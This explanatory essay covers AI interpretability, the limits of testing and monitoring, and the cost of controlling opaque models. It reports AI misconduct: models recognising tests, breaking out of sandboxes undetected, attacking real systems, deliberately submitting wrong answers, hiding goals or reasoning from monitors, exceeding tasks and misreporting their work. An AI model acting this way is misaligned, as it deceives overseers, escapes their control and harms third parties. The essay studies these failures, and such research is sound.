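Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A common way to get this vector, v, is to take the average activations on examples with a feature and subtract the average on examples without it. While the model runs, its activations x become x + αv, where α sets the strength. If v represents politeness, for example, the model should become more polite as α rises, even on subjects that were not in the examples.

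Superposition makes steering likely to have side effects. In the layer with two units, adding the direction for French to a recipe's activations gives (0.5, 0.87), which halves the reading for cookery. A direction can also detect a concept without being useful for controlling it. In the discussion of Marks's objection, another researcher reported that directions found by probes classified inputs well but did not work for steering, whereas the difference between averages worked for both.

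Steering vectors often lose their effect on inputs unlike the ones used to make them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by 27 researchers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and detecting concepts. Steering is still useful for experiments, and Anthropic has used it to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to treat a test as a test. But successful steering shows only that a direction influences behaviour, without explaining that behaviour.

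### Reading activations as text

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool that translates activations into ordinary English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that the tool has two parts. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

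*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents equipped with these autoencoders were better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the autoencoders could succeed even without access to the model's training data, an advantage over searching that data for clues.

However, the reward does not measure whether each sentence is true. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from, so a recurring theme still needs independent confirmation. One way to confirm it is to intervene on the model, as with circuit tracing. Banyan Hill's *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* describes such a test with another Anthropic tool from 2026, the Jacobian lens. Researchers asked Claude how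 many legs the animal that spins webs has, and found the concept "spider" inside the model before it answered "eight". When they replaced the concept with "ant", the answer changed to "six".

### Are the units readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition, which he had helped to make famous. In 2020 he and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a seemingly arbitrary mixture. In October 2026 he argued that the unit detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

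Cammarata found similar patterns in language models. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's example of a unit that responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters. When the Bengali was translated and the strings were decoded, they turned out to be "pr" words too. Cammarata thinks a unit starts with one job and picks up related ones. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a unit's activity) have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He also thinks larger models are easier to read because their units are more specialised. If so, scaling makes the parts of a network more transparent.

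In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the units in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that this is not directly comparable with the new figure of 90 percent, which is for a much newer model. In GPT-2 XL itself, about 70 percent of a sample of 500 units are now said to have one main meaning, which is still a large improvement. But IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and the work is "not a significant update to the big picture". According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata's revision of 30 October says that the famous unit does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

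Nanda's more important objection is that explanations of units may be incomplete. Hindustan Times reports his worry that, even if researchers can make sense of some of what a unit does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a unit for pointed objects combines with a unit for socks to help represent a scheme for world domination. Knowing what each unit responds to is therefore not enough to understand what the network represents by combining them. And if a decision involves 1,000 units, of which 3 percent are unexplained, the roles of 30 units are unknown. Cammarata's technical paper had not appeared at the time of these reactions, so his figures are best treated as a promising estimate of how many units have been labelled.

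### What interpretation costs and how much it explains

Nobody has come close to interpreting a whole frontier model, and nobody has published an estimate of what it would take. According to Barez and colleagues, probes need little computing power but give a coarse picture, while finer methods such as circuit tracing can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. In models that use only some of their weights on each token, changing an activation can also change which weights are used later, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. Researchers are also scarce. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking networks apart in this way.

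Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a frontier model's behaviour can be explained. Anthropic's figure of a quarter is the share of prompts that gave some insight, and it comes from short questions put to a small commercial model. Cammarata's 90 percent is the share of a network's parts. Neither measures behaviour, and Barez and colleagues conclude only that many behaviours remain unexplained. Some may never be explained. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field, as saying that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a very efficient network may be the network itself.

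### Can interpretability catch a deceptive model?

A full explanation of a model may be unnecessary if interpretability tools can find the faults that matter. In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025), Dario Amodei argued that developers need something like a brain scan for AI before models become overwhelmingly powerful. According to Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

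About ten days later, Nanda published a more sceptical essay called "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He argues that every current tool leaves something unexplained, and that finding no sign of deception is very different from showing there is none. He still wants developers to use interpretability, but as one imperfect safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about circuit tracing, that the original model could still contain a deceptive mechanism even if researchers find none in the replacement model.

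The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. A tool could detect most problems and still miss deception, because a deceptive model is the most likely to hide its faults. The two teams' research programmes have also converged. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks completely to work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. His team now investigates why models misbehave, including incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems.

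Amodei's hope has partly come true, since researchers now use interpretability to investigate faults. But nobody has shown that it finds most of them. Tests with planted faults can't show this, because researchers choose which faults to plant. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". Some people still pursue full understanding. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

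### Written reasoning as a partial window

The easiest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering. This should work on hard problems because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so this written reasoning is part of the computation.

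On easier problems, the model can do the work internally, and the text it writes need not reflect that work. In one Jacobian-lens experiment, as Banyan Hill describes it, researchers had Claude copy a sentence while calculating 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the researchers saw the concepts "nine" and then "seven" appear inside the model.

Using circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's written reasoning does not always match its internal computation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it had internal features for the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it claimed to calculate the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence that it had calculated anything. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to that answer. Its explanations after the fact are no more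 reliable. Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and finding the last digit along another, but when asked how it did so, it says that it carried the 1.

Training can weaken the link between a model's text and its computation in two ways. First, if training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning need not stay readable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's reasoning models came to use words such as "marinade" and "watchers" far too often and with unclear meanings. In one case, a model listed ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five of them and deliberately changed two to wrong ones. Second, training can penalise what the text reveals. Anthropic's model with the hidden goal learned to keep that goal secret because training penalised any mention of the supposed flaws, but the behaviour itself continued.

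More capable models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI will need to rely more on tools that read activations directly. Those tools have the same weakness if developers train models against them. Dubach warns that rewarding a model for activations that translate into harmless-looking text would encourage it to produce such activations, whether or not its behaviour improved.

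## What does opacity cost those who must control these systems?

Engineers can control machines too complicated for anyone to understand in full, such as airliners, whose software no single person knows line by line. The gaps in interpretability would matter less if engineers' usual methods also worked on neural networks, but Eerke Boiten argues that they can't.

### Building from parts

Boiten, a professor of cyber security, spent his first 20 years as a researcher on mathematical ways of proving software correct. His argument starts from *compositionality*. A system is compositional if people can understand it from what each part means and how the parts fit together, without looking inside them again. For example, a payroll program might have one module that calculates tax and another that prints payslips. A programmer can verify the tax module by itself while a colleague works on the other,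 and can reuse it elsewhere. If a payslip shows the wrong tax, the programmer finds the faulty rule and corrects it.

Boiten argues that a large neural network has no such parts. Each unit follows an exact formula, but the formulas and connections explain little about what the network does as a whole. Developers therefore can't verify the network piece by piece. They can only test the finished system, and their tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Many networks also give varying answers to the same input, so one correct answer doesn't show that a network will usually get it right.

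Testers of ordinary software also measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run, to see where to look next. Boiten says coverage means nothing in a neural network because every input involves the entire system. Developers cannot repair a fault locally either, because retraining to correct one error changes weights that serve other purposes, which may create new errors where nobody thinks to check. He would therefore keep neural networks out of serious applications, except where something else can reliably catch their mistakes. He forecasts that exponential increases in data and effort will bring "no foundational increase in reliability".

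His claim about parts is a little too strong. Lindsey and colleagues could change Claude's answer by swapping its Texas features for California ones, so those features are parts with a meaning. But nobody has a full list of what else they do, so an engineer can't verify a part once and trust it everywhere.

His point about coverage also needs correcting, though it still holds. Many recent networks use only some of their weights on each token, so a test doesn't run the whole system. But a tester who learned that certain weights had never been active still wouldn't know what situation to try next. Testers can instead cover kinds of situation, such as every language or every type of request, but only the kinds they think of.

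On repair, Boiten goes too far in ruling out regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. Developers do this with every new model, but good results don't show that everything they didn't test has stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 broke out of a test environment about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The two changes may be unrelated, but Anthropic can't find out by reading the model the way a programmer could read the code of a payroll program.

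Whether the forecast was right depends on what "reliability" means. Several important failure rates have fallen a long way, so the forecast has done badly if reliability means a failure rate, but it has held up if reliability means a guarantee. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. Guarantees exist only where something outside the network checks the result, as Lean does for proofs, and Boiten allowed for that case.

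### What testing can establish

Boiten calls AI safety "an intellectually dishonest enterprise" when all its techniques rest on testing. That seems harsh, because tests can produce real knowledge about a system that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and they were right to trust what they saw in patients. A short calculation shows how much knowledge tests can produce.

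Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

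p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1 percent. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a system that carries out 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. If each trial were a long piece of agent work costing $10, the test would cost $30 million, and a cautious developer would have to repeat it after retraining, because the retrained network is a different system.

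The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and the testers recognise failures. A thousand rewordings of one scenario are not a thousand independent trials. When AISI measured how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, it treated its counts as lower limits because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

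### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, unlike aspirin, which acts the same way in a trial as in a patient at home. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports AISI's finding that in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

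If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the 3/n limit fails. Let r be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and take the worst case, in which it never misbehaves in those trials whatever it would do elsewhere. Only the other (1 − r)n trials are evidence about real use, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − r)n)

With 1,800 clean trials and r = 0, the limit is 0.17 percent. With r = 0.96, only 72 of those trials count, and the limit rises to 4.2 percent. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials gives a limit. AISI's 96 percent is not a measurement of r, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test, decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently. But testers usually can't observe r, and a model doesn't have to write down its suspicions. Anthropic says Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always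 verbalized".

Recognising a test can change what a model does. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* describes 2025 experiments on OpenAI models that had been trained not to break rules secretly. When researchers removed the thought that this might be a test from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted the thought, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The training had also made the models more likely to mention being tested (from 0.9 to 5.5 percent of the time for o4-mini), so some of its apparent benefit may have come from the models recognising the tests. The models still misbehaved fairly often when they thought they were being watched, so tests remained useful for finding faults.

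A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in a real situation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had no part in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that its victims aren't real may therefore be partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

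Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because it covers the situations in which the model is actually used, and far more of them than testing does. Anthropic reported that one kind of misconduct appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored. Establishing that figure by testing would take 30,000 trials with no such misconduct. But monitoring counts only the misconduct that the monitor detects.

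### Better behaved and harder to watch

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

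| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the rate fell by more than 90 percent in about five months while the models became more capable. The gap between the last two models is too small to be meaningful, since chance alone could move a rate of 3 percent by nearly a percentage point either way in a test of this size. The large fall is surely not chance, but compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability when it rated the risk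 of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

AISI told models to try to break out and measured how often they did so unnoticed, whereas Anthropic's test measured how often a model breaks out when it could have stayed inside. AISI's monitor could see each model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model, which AISI tested without its usual safeguards, refused to take part in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

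Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less dependable. AISI estimates the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6. A model that can do this can also plan without writing the plan down. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less when told they are being monitored.

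Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

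Asking a model afterwards what it did does not make up for its opacity. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study of cheating, models described their rule-breaking as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming assistant in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

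The tests succeeded in finding a fault before the model reached the public, and the company cancelled the release because of them. The episode also supports much of what Boiten wrote about repair. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished, and Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within what is permitted. A conventional program could have separate settings for these, but training a network to persist can apparently weaken its restraint, and OpenAI could not simply look up what had gone wrong. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model.

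### How large is the alignment tax?

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes from making a system safe. No developer publishes a total, but the events of 2026 allow a rough estimate.

The most visible effect is delay. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on August 7, and by August 18 its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold and testing had slowed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On September 20 a model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and didn't release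 GPT-6.2 Astra until November. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says was independent of any security incident. These pauses overlap and didn't stop all work, so a reasonable guess is that each company lost one to two months, or roughly a tenth of the year.

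Monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, having a second copy read everything an agent wrote would add a fifth to the cost of the writing, plus the cost of the second copy's verdicts and any other material it had to read. Companies can spend less by having a cheap program screen the work first. OpenAI does this, sending only suspicious activity to automated investigators.

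The staff costs are harder to estimate, but one investigation gives a sense of their scale. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken one person nearly 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic used AI agents instead, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Outside evaluators have lost time too. AISI suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

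Safeguards reduce the performance users get. In Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, they redirect requests flagged as risky in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic said this would happen in under 5 percent of sessions and admitted that some of the requests would be harmless. Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. During training, Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's skill at some kinds of AI research to about the level of Opus 5.5.

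In 2026, controlling opaque systems took up perhaps a tenth of development time, added up to about a fifth to the cost of running agents, and weakened the answer in a few percent of sessions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that evaluations and monitoring are expensive but says that slowing down "will be well worth this cost", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Companies with this overhead still released record-breaking models every few months.

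But these figures measure what companies chose to spend, not what adequate safety would cost. Several incidents happened before the heaviest spending began, so the earlier rate of spending was evidently too low. If the standard were the kind of guarantee Boiten wants, the tax on a large network would be unknown, because nobody can supply that guarantee at any price.

### Does the tax grow with scale?

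Many measures of behaviour have improved with newer models. Besides the sandbox results, Mythos 5 had the best score yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Gemini 4 Argon is also very good at resisting such attacks and makes up facts less often, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Safeguards against misuse have improved too. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though they still found one in every system they tested.

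Other measures have worsened. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some of Mythos 5.2's safeguard scores slipped noticeably, though not enough to worry him.

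Some measures show no trend. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study of cheating, the share of runs in which the model broke rules fell from 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 to 11.4 percent for its successor, GPT-5.5, then rose to 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance could explain these differences. The two Claude models had lower rates, 9.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Sabotage was just as irregular in AISI's tests of Claude. Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem.

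More capable models therefore don't have to behave worse, and a developer that works on a particular fault can often reduce it. The measures that have deteriorated most consistently are those evaluators need to confirm good behaviour, such as how rarely a model suspects a test and how much of its reasoning it writes down. This part of the burden probably grows with ability. It also grows with the length of tasks, because under the 3/n rule evaluators need 3,000 clean trials to reach a limit of 0.1 percent whether a trial takes a minute or a day, and a day of agent work costs far more to run and to check. Delays also forgo more progress when models improve faster. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they were before October 2025, as METR estimates, a six-week pause now forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week pause did then.

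### What would remain if the system were readable?

Some of these failures have causes other than opacity. Any capable system does damage if people give it a badly specified goal. In AISI's study of cheating, one model was given a task that was impossible because the testers had misconfigured it, and the model looked for a way into AISI's own systems. A program made of readable rules might do the same if it were told only to solve the task and could search widely enough for ways to do so. The designers of GPT-6.1 Astra would also have had to decide how much initiative an agent should take, however it worked inside, just as employers must decide this for their staff.

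Faulty networks and careless internet access are ordinary security problems. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm 15 minutes after the model got out on September 20, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. Operators can switch off a model without understanding it, but someone has to notice that it is misbehaving.

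Software doesn't need to be opaque to recognise tests either. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with conventional software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. But investigators could eventually find the code and see exactly what triggered it. Developers can't yet do that with a model that recognises tests. Its written reasoning can show some cases where it treats a situation as a possible test, and interpretability tools may reveal others, but neither method can establish that the model will behave the same way when it doesn't treat the situation as a possible test.

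People might lose control of even a system with readable parts if its work went far beyond what they could follow. OpenAI's leaders argue that this could happen with a fully aligned system, according to InfoCom. A readable program could make plans as long and difficult as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people would be no better able to follow them.

A more transparent method would therefore remove only part of the burden of controlling these systems. Developers would still have to block dangerous requests in biology and keep untrusted agents off the internet. They would save the most work in finding out why a model had gone wrong, checking that a repair had not broken something else, and running the millions of trials they now use in place of reading the program.

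## Would another method be easier to understand?

Switching methods would save developers that work only if the new method were easier to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have called neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a grid of numbers, here the weights between two layers. The phrase suggests that the matrices themselves make the networks hard to read, and that a system made of something else might be readable. Since at least 2022, AI safety researchers have argued over whether this is true or whether any system that could do the same tasks would be about as hard to read.

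### Are the matrices to blame?

General intelligence may need a huge network of simple units. Every intelligent animal has one, and animals seem to have become more intelligent largely by growing bigger ones, even though large heads make human childbirth dangerous. In AI, too, networks overtook programs that experts had spent decades designing. But evolution works by small changes and does not select for designs that people can understand, so brains are weak evidence about what engineers could build. Intelligence might also need simple units only in the hardware, and not in the program. A computer processor consists of billions of simple transistors, yet people write readable programs for it.

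Defenders of the matrices add that these are the most readable networks anyone knows how to build. Neurons in a brain fire at their own times, and measuring the strength of a single connection takes a lot of work. An artificial network multiplies its matrices in a fixed order, and every weight is recorded. One advantage of brains is their fairly fixed layout. The visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head, whereas retraining a network can move a function to a different place. Designers could imitate the brain's layout by joining several networks through narrow channels that people can monitor.

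The defenders' most important claim is that a model is hard to understand because of how much it has to cover, rather than how it is structured. A system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to contain information about almost everything people write about, from the colour of tyres to the etiquette of weddings, and a full description of that would be long in any notation. The defenders are surely right about the size of the problem, but the structure adds difficulties of its own. For example, superposition mixes unrelated concepts, such as French and cookery, in the same units, though nothing about those subjects requires it.

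A system's structure can also help an investigator decide where to look. Suppose one part of a system predicts what will happen (a world model) and another scores how desirable each outcome is (a value function). Even if both parts were unreadable, an investigator who wanted to know the system's goals could concentrate on the value function. A language model has no such division. The benefit would be greatest if developers trained the two parts separately, since training them together could leave some of the system's preferences hidden in its predictions.

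### A readable program may exist without anyone being able to find it

If programmers had written a chatbot as good as ChatGPT in clean, well-commented Python, it would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a syllable counter for poetry and a giant list of facts. If someone changed "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", the chatbot would include penguins in its poems about Canada and might guess that Canadians used to eat them.

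Some critics of deep learning think that success in interpretability would prove that a program people can understand could do what a neural network does. They reason that a full explanation of the network would describe its procedure in terms people can follow, and that this description could be written as a program. They therefore ask why researchers don't write the program in the first place.

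A program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Many networks use units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, can therefore copy the network exactly by asking whether each unit would be on and then applying the right sum. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and the tree may need a separate ending for each. Ten units need at most 1,024 endings, while 300 could need 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No method of growing decision trees from data would ever produce a tree that large, and nobody could read it.

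Optimists reply that this shows only that decision trees are a bad choice. For decades people wrote the scoring formulas of chess programs by hand, and these were good enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. People might have kept improving them if neural networks had not come along, and perhaps readable programs for other tasks would also have arrived, only later. But chess is a narrow task, with six kinds of piece and one board. The nearest attempt at a readable program for everything was Cyc, and writing it proved too much work for its staff.

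If researchers learn to translate networks into readable programs, developers can read the networks they already have. So the argument is a reason to abandon networks only if people could write such programs without training a network first.

### Labels and what they refer to

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, argues in Communications of the ACM that the two kinds of system differ in principle, because an explanation is an inference run backwards. A symbolic program keeps a record of how it combined its parts, so a person can retrace the steps. A unit in a neural network might output 0.87, but infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give that output, so Saba concludes that nobody can ever work back to the reasons.

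This proves less than he thinks, because an investigator can see more than the 0.87. She can look up the actual inputs and weights, as researchers do in circuit tracing, but she can't look up what the inputs mean.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that symbolic systems have the same problem, but that it is harder to see. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which things affect the probability of others. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the program's calculations don't use them. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If the labels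 were replaced with random strings, the diagram would be no easier to interpret than a few units of a neural network.

A rule can mislead in the same way. Suppose a hospital's program contains the rule "if infection and fever, give antibiotics". Doctors read the rule and approve it. But the program sets "infection" to true whenever a patient's record contains a particular billing code, and clerks enter that code for everyone tested for infection. If only 30 of every 100 feverish patients with the code are infected, the other 70 get antibiotics they don't need. If the programmers had called the symbol X17, someone would probably have asked what it meant. Wentworth suggests that people are lucky deep learning is winning, because they can at least see that they don't understand it.

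Critics in the discussion of Wentworth's essay thought its title too strong. One pointed out that the number of unlabelled parts matters. If one method needs 5 and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to understand, although the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion would hardly matter. Another observed that researchers would celebrate if they looked inside a neural network and found it doing orderly calculations on a big Bayesian network. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network starts with that much understanding, even if its nodes have no labels. Wentworth partly accepted this.

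A researcher in probabilistic programming gave examples of large systems that people can read, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which calculates how light falls on a scene) and GLEAMviz (which simulates epidemics). Perhaps no one person understands the whole of any of these systems, but its programmers can check what each part means. The examples show that useful systems can be readable, but they all cover subjects that people already understood well enough to write down.

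In another exchange about the essay, a participant argued that the comparison should be between systems with equal abilities. To match a neural network, a logical or probabilistic system would have to generate most of its own structure from data, and nobody would have labelled that structure. At the rate Cyc's staff wrote assertions, labelling a billion learned nodes would take about 67,000 person-years. AI could write the labels much faster, but people would then have to check whether they were true, which is the problem researchers already face with neural networks.

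### Where readable models do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that many important decisions don't require an opaque model. Her argument concerns tabular data, in which each row is a person or an event and each column is a named quantity such as age or income. With such data, she said, a short list of rules or a simple points system is often about as accurate as the most complicated model.

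Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a short set of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. A defendant can check the prediction by hand and dispute any fact it relies on.

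Rudin's explanation is that tabular data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple, so it is worth searching for one.

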